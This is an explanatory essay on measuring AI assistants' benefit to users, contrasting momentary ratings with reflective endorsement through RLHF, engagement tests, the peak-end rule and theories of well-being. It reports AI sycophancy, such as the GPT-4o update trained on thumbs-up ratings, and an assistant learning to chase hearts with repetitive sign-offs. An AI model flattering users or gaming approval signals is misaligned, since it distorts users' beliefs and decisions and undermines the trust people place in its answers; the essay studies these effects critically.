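# Momentary satisfaction versus reflective endorsement as measures of AI benefit

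## What AI benefit means and how it is usually measured

Companies that build AI assistants and researchers who study them need to know whether an assistant helps its users. The easiest way to judge this is to ask users right away. Momentary satisfaction is a user's approval of an AI interaction during or just after it, measured, for example, by a thumbs-up or a rating from 1 to 5. Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of an interaction, or of a whole pattern of use, after thinking it over with relevant information, often including the consequences. The two often match. When they don't, people disagree about which one shows that the AI helped. This matters in practice because companies train and select their models partly on momentary satisfaction.

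### One message, four measures

Suppose a woman has argued with her partner, and on Tuesday she asks an AI assistant to write the message she can't find the words for. The draft is fluent and firm and takes her side, so she gives it five stars and sends it. On Wednesday she gets a cold reply and asks the assistant what to say next. On Thursday she rereads her first message, thinks it sounds nothing like her, and wishes she hadn't sent it. A month later the couple are barely speaking. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found people in her position among real users of Anthropic's assistant Claude, some of whom wrote "it wasn't me" about the message they had sent.

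Her story contains four measures of benefit. The first is her rating, the five stars she gave on Tuesday. The second is her choice to return on Wednesday, which a company would log as engagement. The third is her later judgment, which is what she thinks on Thursday after seeing the reply and having time to consider it. The fourth is the outcome, which is what happened to the relationship. An outcome measure tracks changes in a person's life or abilities, separately from their opinion of the AI.

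Each of these can be interpreted in more than one way. She came back on Wednesday because Tuesday's message had gone badly, but in the logs her visit looks the same as a delighted customer's. Her regret on Thursday might fade by the summer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) formally defines reflective endorsement in terms of the person's preferences at the time of evaluation, so evaluating on a different date can give a different result. And the couple might have stopped speaking even if she had sent something different.

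Outcome measures, like ratings, often come from questionnaires, but the questions are about the person rather than the product. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) surveys scales of this kind that psychologists have built for loneliness, social detachment, mental workload, satisfaction with life and sense of purpose. It also covers scales for usability and product satisfaction, which belong with star ratings.

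### How companies collect ratings

Most assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some products ask for a star rating at the end of a session. Others show two answers side by side and ask which is better. Companies also infer approval from behavior. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Besides thumbs and "love" emojis, the team logged whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes of an answer, and treated this as a sign of satisfying content.

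Users rarely rate responses explicitly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's general assistant received a heart. The hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users bonded with the AI, and users often left one to close a conversation warmly. The data therefore overrepresent certain people at certain moments, and the lack of a heart on the other 99.9% of messages is hard to interpret.

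Paid annotators give a judgment every time, but they often disagree. Nie and colleagues had three annotators choose the more engaging of two answers, then trained models to predict the choices. When they tested the models against the pick of one annotator chosen at random, training barely improved accuracy, which stayed near 60%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from about 67% to 71% for one type of model. A good deal of a single annotator's preference is noise, at least when the question is which answer is more engaging.

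### How ratings shape a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgments to train the assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The usual reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

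P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If two drafts have equal scores, a person has a 50% chance of picking either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring draft about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The score therefore predicts which of two drafts a person will pick when they read them. The calculation includes nothing that happens afterward unless a developer collects that data separately.

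Thumbs and hearts need a slightly different model, which estimates the chance that an answer will receive the reaction. Han and colleagues trained such a model on a million examples, then trained an assistant using a weighted combination of its score and scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the assistant with real users. The version with a small weight on hearts received them 9.7% more often than the version that ignored them, and the version with three times that weight received them 28% more often. The helpfulness score fell as the weight grew. The assistant's tone also became bubblier, and under strong optimization it could learn to seek reactions with repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

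User approval is only one of the signals used in commercial training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also lists correctness, safety and conformity with the company's written rules. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, with several changes that included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users more than was warranted. Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it, while some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, but began to withdraw it three days later. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback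 had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In an earlier notice, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Random assignment and effect sizes

Han and colleagues also checked whether new users who gave more hearts were more likely to return. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. This correlation doesn't show that pleasing answers cause people to come back. Someone who arrives enthusiastic about AI will probably give more hearts and return more often, whatever the answers are like. The researchers adjusted for how much each person used the assistant on the first day, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between users.

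Random assignment deals with this. Researchers let chance decide who gets which version of an assistant, or who gets one at all. With enough people, the groups are then alike on average in enthusiasm, loneliness, patience and every other trait, measured or not. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the assistant is the likely cause. Companies routinely do this in "A/B tests". Nie and colleagues typically ran each new model on 10% of traffic for a week while another 10% stayed on the old one. Seven of the eight models they launched raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of how regularly people used the characters and up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users used them.

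Random assignment can show that a change caused an outcome, but researchers still have to choose an outcome that reflects benefit. Meta's tests are proper experiments, and they establish that people chatted more. A reward model can fail to predict even that. The reward model trained on user traffic scored one version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but engagement among active users then fell by 2.9%.

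Experiments on long-term effects have their own problems, which Mitchell and colleagues describe. Participants drop out, volunteers may differ from other people, and people who know that researchers are reading their chats may chat differently. The experiments also measure an average effect, so an assistant that helps half its users and harms the other half by the same amount will appear to have no effect.

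Studies use different scales, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), the ordinary spread of scores between people:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) / SD

If people's satisfaction typically varies by 2 points around the average, and an assistant raises the average by 1 point, the effect is 0.5 standard deviations (SD). As a rule of thumb, many researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports that users of an AI chatbot were more satisfied than a control group by 0.86 SD at first and by 0.32 SD at a later measurement. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user was initially more satisfied than about 81% of the control group, and later than about 63%. Commitment to the goal did not differ significantly at either point. Anyone relying on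 the first satisfaction score alone would greatly overestimate the benefit.

Studies without random assignment also report results in standard deviations. *MemUse* (2026) collected ratings from 29 users over 1,270 sessions and found that responses 1 SD longer were associated with satisfaction about 0.18 SD higher. This association is modest, though length was the strongest of the four predictors tested. Effects of the same size in SDs can also differ in importance. To most people, 0.3 SD less loneliness matters more than 0.3 SD more satisfaction with a chatbot.

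### Three accounts of a good life

Which measure to trust most depends partly on what it means to benefit someone, which philosophers have long debated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the standard division into three theories.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. They have the most reason to care about ratings, which come closest to how an experience felt. But they count the whole life, including a month of misery as well as the relief on Tuesday, so they need many readings over time. Robert Nozick objected to hedonism by imagining a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as the experience of writing a great novel, while you lay plugged into it. Many people would refuse, apparently because they want to write the novel, not just feel that they have.

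Desire theorists say that people benefit from getting what they want. Economists adopted this view because pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed. The view supports treating a user's choice to return to an AI system as a sign of benefit. Derek Parfit's counterexample is a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free and unlimited supply then satisfies. The addict gets what he wants every day and is no better off for it. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or ask what a person would want if fully informed. These versions give more weight to a user's later judgment than to the return visit.

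Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people, and not merely because people enjoy or want them. This view favors measuring outcomes, such as whether a user learned anything or still has a relationship. The standard objection is that somebody has to write the list and may impose it on people who reject it. Defenders can reply that autonomy belongs on the list, and that believing something is good for a person doesn't justify forcing it on them.

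*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents this dispute as a fictional meeting at a technology company that must choose a number to optimize. One executive proposes engagement, with an occasional check on whether users are doing what they most want to do. Another would minimize the regret people feel when they review their past activity. A third would rely on more experienced users or on experts. A good objection to minimizing regret is that people who regret a choice might have regretted the alternative even more, and they never find out.

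A company or researcher can identify some benefits and harms without deciding which theory of well-being is correct. A month of loneliness is a harm under all three theories because it is unpleasant, hardly anyone wants it, and it leaves a person short of friendship. The theories differ on cases like the contented user who has drifted away from old friends and doesn't miss them.

### Where the measures agree and where they part

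The measures often agree. A programmer who asks for a script, runs it and sees that it works will rate it highly, come back with the next task and have no regrets the following week. The same is true when a user asks for a fact they can check. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) criticizes training on immediate approval but accepts it as a reasonable objective for coding, retrieval and summarization, because users can judge success in those tasks more or less right away.

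They expect problems when users ask about relationships, moral questions, hard decisions and long-term goals. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who sends mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but repeated every few days for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation. Ratings of single answers would not show this problem. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial in which people who talked to a flattering assistant found the conversations more helpful and their real-world social interactions less satisfying.

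Momentary satisfaction and reflective endorsement are more likely to differ when an answer's consequences arrive after the rating, or depend on people who never rate it, such as the user's partner. They are also more likely to differ when the user can't tell a good answer from one that merely reads well, or when the useful answer is unwelcome. Requests for personal advice often have all four features. Requests for code usually have few of them, though a student who hands in working code may have learned nothing from it.

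Sharma and colleagues had AI models label 1.5 million Claude conversations for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with roughly 5% in health and wellness and under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. These figures are based on a model's labels of what might go wrong, so they don't measure actual harm. They do suggest that an average rating across all of an assistant's traffic would be a poor measure of how well it helps with a message to a partner, because so much of that traffic is technical work.

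## Experienced, remembered and decision utility, and the split between wanting and liking

A person who gives an AI conversation four stars is summarizing several minutes of experience in one number, from memory. Psychologists have studied how people make such summaries of films, cold-water immersion and medical procedures. These summaries can differ from how the experience felt at the time, and people tend to rely on them when choosing what to repeat.

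### Three meanings of utility

In 1789, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists later used the word to mean the weight an outcome carries in a person's decisions, which they infer from the person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argued that researchers need both concepts. They called Bentham's experienced utility and the economists' decision utility.

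Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him, even though one of them hurts him.

To measure experienced utility, researchers ask people how they feel at each moment, or look for physical signs such as facial expressions. They add up these readings over time to get the total utility of the episode. Remembered utility is the person's own judgment afterward of how good or bad the whole episode was. The 1997 paper also discusses predicted utility, which is how much people expect to enjoy something. People often predict this badly. In two experiments, they couldn't foresee whether a week of repeatedly eating ice cream or yogurt, or listening to music, would make them like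 it more or less.

In the story of the quarrel, the woman's relief as she read the draft was experienced utility. Her five-star rating was closer to remembered utility, although the memory was only minutes old. Her return on Wednesday revealed decision utility, and a company that looked only at her choices would be like someone watching the amnesiac pick a toaster.

### When it makes sense to add up moments

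Adding up moments seems natural for some experiences, such as the painful daily injections that Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) use as an example. If nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of two, then the total suffering is the sum of the pain from each injection.

Kahneman and colleagues worked out in 1997 what has to be true for this to work in general. They proposed three conditions:

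1. Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged.
2. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

They proved that, given some technical assumptions about continuity, these conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks experiences by

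U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is a reading of how good or bad the person feels at time t, and v converts each reading into a value. This value never falls as the reading rises, and it is zero for a neutral moment. If equal differences between readings represent equal differences in feeling, v is unnecessary and the total is the readings added up over time.

The formula ignores the order of events and weights early and late moments equally. A hard walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, but the readings taken during the walk are meant to include that effect. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that few episodes may meet the formula's requirements, since the measurement has to capture everything relevant about each moment and the episode has to be independent of the others it is combined with. A chat about a quarrel seems unlikely to meet them, because the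 partner's reply the next day changes what the chat was worth.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

Even someone who doubts the formula would probably accept that adding pain to the end of a painful experience shouldn't make it better. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people's choices are consistent with this principle.

Thirty-two male students each put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C. This was still unpleasant, but less so for most of them. Half the students did the short trial first. All the students expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the two to repeat.

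Twenty-two of the 32 students chose to repeat the long trial. None would have if they had been trying to minimize pain. Of the 21 whose discomfort had clearly dropped during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. All 32 students had been reporting their discomfort continuously, which might have drawn attention to the ending, so the researchers repeated the experiment without this step. Again most people, 24 of 37, chose the long trial.

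On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. That can't be right, since it contained all the pain of the short one and more. One student, after comparing the durations, muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense."

The researchers explained this with what psychologists now call the peak-end rule. People judge an experience roughly by averaging its most intense moment and its last moment. On a scale from 0 to 14, average discomfort was about 8.4 at the end of the short trial. In the long trial it was about the same after 60 seconds and then fell by 2.65 points. Taking the 60-second readings as the peaks, the peak-end average is about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. Length doesn't enter into this average, and psychologists call people's tendency to ignore how long an experience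 lasts duration neglect.

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found the same pattern among patients having colonoscopies at a Toronto hospital. The patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain. That rating correlated 0.67 with the average of the worst pain and the pain near the end. It correlated only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, although some procedures took four minutes and others more than an hour.

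Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomized trial with 682 patients to test whether a gentler ending improves the memory of the procedure, which a correlation can't show. For half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in place for up to three minutes before removing it. Nobody told the patients which group they were in. Those who had the longer procedure reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 against 4.9). The difference in memory is small, about 0.2 SD, but unlikely to be due to chance.

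The effect on behavior was less certain. Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, 53% of patients with the gentler ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. After the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the gentler ending, with a plausible range of 2% to 96%.

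### How well the peak-end rule has held up

In the trial, average pain across the whole procedure correlated more strongly with remembered discomfort (0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) did alone. This fits poorly with a strict version of the rule.

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results from the research literature. Peak-end scores predicted people's later judgments well, with a correlation of 0.58, but the plain average of all the moments did about as well. The length of an experience had essentially no effect, so the evidence for duration neglect looks strong. It is less clear that peaks and endings have a special influence, because an experience with a high peak and a good ending usually has a high average too. A person who remembered only the average would therefore appear to be following the peak-end rule.

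In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) asked 1,889 people several times a day for four weeks how happy they felt, and then asked for an overall judgment. The average of the daily answers explained 45.7% of the variation in how strongly people agreed that "In general, I feel happy". Adding each person's happiest moment and last moment raised this to 48.1%. When the researchers instead asked people to estimate their average answer over the four weeks, the peak and the ending added almost nothing. Peaks and endings therefore distort memory in everyday life only slightly, and a more precise question can reduce the distortion.

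People also remembered being happier, more anxious and more stressed than their daily answers indicated. *How was your day?* (Neubauer and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that people exaggerated the day's negative feelings when they looked back in the evening. Their evening ratings were slightly biased toward the worst and most recent moments, but mostly agreed with the day's average.

The peak-end rule may also not apply to AI chats, many of which are small and mildly pleasant. *No peak-end rule for simple positive experiences in children and adults* (2019) reports an experiment in which people rated their satisfaction with gifts they received. The rule predicts that following a very desirable gift with a less desirable one will lower the rating, but the researchers found little evidence of this. Chats also differ from the brief episodes in the early laboratory studies, in which people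 sat passively and felt either good or bad throughout. A chat user steers the conversation and may be annoyed one minute and delighted the next.

### Two four-minute chats

Suppose two users report how good each minute of a chat feels, from 0 (neutral) to 10. One user's chat is steady, while the other's starts badly and improves. The table also includes the improving chat with its minutes in roughly reverse order.

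| Chat | Score each minute | Total | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Improving | 2, 2, 9, 8 | 21 | 8.5 |
| Worsening | 9, 8, 2, 2 | 21 | 5.5 |

The steady chat gives more pleasure in total, but if users follow the peak-end rule, the improving chat will get a much higher rating at the end. The worsening chat will get the lowest rating of the three, although it contains the same minutes as the improving one. If users remember the average instead, the steady chat will get the highest rating, with 6 against 5.25. Given the mixed evidence, a company couldn't confidently infer from the ratings which chat had been more pleasant overall. Length would be even harder to infer, because another four minutes at 6 would double the steady chat's total without changing its average or its peak-end score.

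The totals assume that going from 2 to 3 adds as much pleasure as going from 8 to 9. If the higher steps are worth more, the ranking can change. Squaring the scores, which is one way to represent this, gives the steady chat 144 and the improving chat 153. The totals also depend on where the neutral point is. If 5 were neutral, a fifth minute scored 4 would make a chat worse, whereas in the table it would add 4 points. The usual five-star scale doesn't mark a neutral point.

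What happened in those last two minutes also matters. The assistant may have fixed a bug that the user had been working on all afternoon. The high rating would then reflect a real success, and the total of 21 would undervalue the chat, because the user came for working code, not four pleasant minutes. Or the assistant may have stopped asking awkward questions and told the user that an argument with their partner was entirely the partner's fault. The scores and the rating could be identical in both cases.

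### Wanting without liking

In the cases so far, people chose what they remembered liking. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have spent decades studying the more troubling possibility that people can come to want something more without liking it more.

The evidence for separating wanting from liking began with rats. They lick their lips when they taste something sweet, much as human babies do, which gives researchers a measure of liking that doesn't depend on what the animal chooses. Scientists used to think that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily and pursued no other reward, but they still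 licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued and ate more food but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

Pleasure seems to depend on different circuits from wanting. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes a fragile network of small "hedonic hotspots" that can amplify liking, in contrast to the large, robust system behind wanting. The separation is only partial. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* (2026) calls the circuits for wanting and liking food "overlapping but distinct".

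Studies of people also suggest that wanting can change without liking. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people want rewards but not how much they like them, and patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate chocolate milkshakes as highly as people without the disease. Some drugs for Parkinson's directly stimulate dopamine receptors, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, in some cases to gamble, shop or binge eat. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder increasingly wanted alcohol, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

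In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small for them to notice any effect, and they said both buttons were worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more often.

Robinson and Berridge use these findings to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive to reminders of the drug. The sensitivity can last for years, so the urge to take the drug can return long after withdrawal has ended, even in someone who doesn't expect to enjoy it much. On this theory, the heaviest users' behavior can be a poor guide to how much pleasure they get.

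There are good reasons to hesitate before applying this theory to software that people can't seem to put down. The theory was originally about drugs, which act on the brain directly. Robinson and Berridge have since extended it to gambling, binge eating and compulsive sex, citing brain scans that show unusually strong responses to the relevant cues, but they apply it only to some people with these problems, not to everyone with a strong habit. Even among people who try heroin, most don't become addicted. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* points out that wanting and liking usually rise and fall together outside addiction and similar problems.

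The word "wanting" can also mislead. Robinson and Berridge put it in quotation marks because they mean an urge triggered by a cue such as the sight of a bottle. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* contrasts this with ordinary desire for a goal. A programmer who opens an AI assistant forty times a day may have forty problems to solve, so frequent use alone is not evidence of a sensitized dopamine system.

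Another finding often cited in discussions of apps is that rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that predicts it every time. An assistant whose answers are sometimes wonderful and sometimes useless is unpredictable in a loosely similar way, but the idea that this draws people back to a chat is a guess until somebody tests it. A proper test would separately track how much people want to use an AI system and how much they enjoy it over time, as one month-long trial of AI conversation has done.

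Meta's team treated continued conversation as a sign of satisfying content, which it probably usually is. But wanting can grow while liking stays flat, so a company that sees engagement rise still has to check whether enjoyment rose with it.

### Which utility should count?

The best argument for adding up momentary experience is that the students in the cold-water experiment had no good reason to choose more pain. People who see the two options described side by side almost always pick the less painful one. They make the mistake when they compare their memories of the two and choose the one they dislike less. The total is also the same whenever it is calculated, whereas people making a choice tend to give too much weight to the present.

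Kahneman and colleagues suspected in 1997 that some addicts don't regret their addiction partly because they remember the intense pleasures and neglect how long the milder misery lasted. If so, the absence of regret is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems. Someone could misjudge their use of an AI companion in the same way if the chats are intensely comforting but their evenings are otherwise a little lonelier than they used to be.

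Defenders of memory can correctly reply that people live with their memories for much longer than with the original moments, but the method of adding up moments can include this, because remembering is itself an experience. The 1997 paper's example of an extended outcome is a safari in Kenya together with the slide shows and storytelling afterward. A stronger reply, drawing on Nozick's machine, is that people care about things besides how they feel, which an overall judgment can take into account and a record of pleasure can't. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin accepted this from the start, and meant their method for cases where someone has already decided, on other grounds, that pleasure and pain are what matter. That includes a minute in cold water, but not advice about whether to leave a partner.

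The colonoscopy trial complicates the choice, because remembering a procedure as less painful than it was may be useful. If that memory brings a patient back for a screening that catches a cancer, a few extra minutes of discomfort are worth it. Few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain just to improve their memory of the procedure, yet the cold-water results suggest that patients who had tried both versions would prefer the longer one. The 1993 paper ends with the question of which preference a doctor should respect, and does not answer it.

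Letting people's choices decide has an appeal that doesn't depend on their choosing well. The 1997 paper rejects the argument that people should be left alone because they know what is good for them, but it doesn't recommend overruling them, since freedom has value and those with the power to coerce may abuse it.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman wrote that he no longer defined well-being by experience alone, because people's goals matter so much to what they do and how they feel about it. He thought it equally untenable to rely on memory alone and ignore how people feel as they live, so he settled on a hybrid view that counts both.

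Misremembering pleasure also does little to undermine a judgment that isn't about pleasure. The woman who reread her message on Thursday may have remembered accurately how good it felt to send it. She regretted it because her partner replied coldly and the words didn't sound like her, neither of which would have appeared in even the most accurate minute-by-minute record of Tuesday evening.

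## What reflective endorsement is and whether it has authority

On Tuesday the woman wanted to send the message, but by Thursday she wished she hadn't wanted to. The case for trusting her later judgment over her earlier one rests partly on philosophical work about how people regard their own desires.

### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals because they can have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or be rid of, a first-order desire. A second-order volition, in Frankfurt's terms, is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. In Frankfurt's example, described in teaching notes from Pomona College, a doctor who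 treats addicts wants to feel their craving to learn what it is like, but doesn't want to act on it.

Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. One craves the drug but desperately wants not to act on the craving. Another is delighted to be addicted. The third, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", has never considered whether he wants to want the drug. All three take it, so we couldn't tell them apart from a record of their behavior.

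It isn't obvious why the second-order desire should take priority. People can also have desires about their second-order desires, and so on without end. In 1975 Gary Watson objected that it is arbitrary to stop the series by declaring oneself committed at some level. According to Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later admitted that his account of such commitment was "terribly obscure". The woman could wish on Friday that she cared less about how her messages sound, and that wish wouldn't automatically take priority over Thursday's. A plainer reason to favor Thursday's judgment over Tuesday's is that she had seen the reply by then.

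### What a better-informed person would want

Richard Brandt turned this advantage into a test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The test is to imagine a person repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. He named the process "cognitive psychotherapy", but he excluded much of what therapists do, including the use of prestige, praise, blame, rewards and relaxation, because these could introduce someone else's values. Warm encouragement from an AI assistant would therefore not count as part of the process.

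Sennett objects in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the test counts some self-destructive desires as rational. A man who eats compulsively, knows the dangers and still wants to eat has a rational desire by Brandt's definition. So does an alcoholic who has already lost his family and his job because of his drinking. Brandt accepted that some desires learned early in life would survive any amount of information, and he counted them as rational.

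Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines an actual person, A, and A+, the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and no flaws in his reasoning about how to get what he wants. Railton then asks what A+ would want himself to want if he were about to step into A's place. If A is a compulsive eater, A+ might still crave food but want A to be free of the craving.

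Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie can't tell from how he feels that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to drink clear fluids, although Lonnie would find them distasteful. Tad, another traveler in the same condition, happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and feels better. Railton concludes that people have interests that are matters of fact and that help explain how their lives go, whether or not they know about them.

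David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires determine a person's good should prefer informed desires to actual ones. People check the batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If information makes desires more accurate in the same way, there must already be a truth about what is good for the person, which desires track rather than determine.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, uses an ice cream tasting to explain why information matters to desires. A careful taster cleans her palate between flavors so that she doesn't taste the toothpaste she used earlier. This makes sure that her preference is about the flavor in front of her, without assuming that one flavor is objectively best. Information does the same for other desires, since without it people want something they have imagined. Sobel's argument also implies that a later judgment deserves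 more weight to the extent that the person has found out what the option was really like, and not just because time has passed.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein turned a similar idea into a standard for public policy in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge, such as a reminder or a default setting, steers people without removing any of their options. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that nudges should leave people "better off, as judged by themselves", and some AI developers now describe their aims in similar terms.

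Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, uses invented cases to show where the standard is clear. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages, which he is glad to get. Ted smokes and wishes he had never started. Graphic pictures on the packet upset him so much that he quits, and he is glad he did. Both men wanted the result beforehand and approved of it afterward.

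Jonathan's case is harder. He liked talking on the phone while driving until some vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He approves of the warnings only after they have changed his mind. Mary's case is harder still. Her employer enrolls her by default in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with broad coverage, she would have liked that one just as much.

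AI assistants can affect people in all of these ways. Reminding a student about a deadline they care about resembles Luke's text messages. Talking a user into a new view of their marriage is closer to Jonathan's warnings, and the user's gratitude afterward is not conclusive evidence that it helped.

### Four versions that a researcher could measure

To apply any of this, a researcher has to decide when to ask people, what to tell them first and what to have them judge.

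| Version | A possible question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after a delay | A week later, are you glad you had this conversation? | The person may have learned nothing new |
| Approval after seeing the consequences | Now that you know how it turned out, are you glad you took the advice? | Good advice can turn out badly, and bad advice well |
| Approval after learning how the system influenced them | Now that you know why it answered as it did, do you still approve? | The wording of the explanation can sway the answer |
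| Approval of a whole pattern of use | Are you glad about how you have used it over the past three months? | The answer depends on the end date and on what else the person could have done |

A delay is the easiest of the four to arrange and, on Sobel's reasoning, the weakest. It lets a mood pass, but people's answers also change over time for no good reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that AI systems should follow changes in people's moral preferences when the later decisions reflect proper deliberation, and that it can be right to ignore other changes.

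Telling people how the system influenced them is useful because it should weaken the effect of manipulation but not of honest persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) explains that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, whereas manipulation undermines their reasoning.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence. Its counterexample is the "roach motel", a design that is easy to get into and hard to get out of, whose victims often know what is happening. The objection doesn't apply to the third version in the table, which requires approval as well as awareness, since few people approve of a subscription they can't cancel. A related but more serious worry is that if the harm lies in not noticing, the obvious remedy is to train users to be more alert, when it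 might be better to regulate the company.

*Constructive Alignment* evaluates a whole pattern of use by asking whether the person, on the chosen end date, would prefer a readily available alternative to what they did. A researcher could instead require approval throughout a period, or add up later regrets and give distant ones less weight. The formal definition doesn't specify which parts of the history count as changeable, and this could decide the result. Someone looking back on three months of evenings with an AI companion may regret them if the alternative was seeing friends, but not if it was watching television.

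All four versions share a problem that Railton mentions in a footnote. Merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to change them, so a follow-up survey partly creates the judgments it records.

### People who have adapted

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the fox in *Sour Grapes* to describe adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing because what they wanted is out of reach. If people adapted this way without limit, they would be satisfied by whatever happened to them, and their satisfaction would be useless as a guide to how to treat them.

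Elster objects that adaptive preferences aren't autonomous. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes this from the objection raised by Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, who are concerned with people who have grown used to deprivation. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes such people's subjective well-being as higher than their circumstances warrant.

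Both objections apply to the contented user who has drifted away from old friends and doesn't miss them. He may have stopped wanting company because people were difficult and the assistant was always available.

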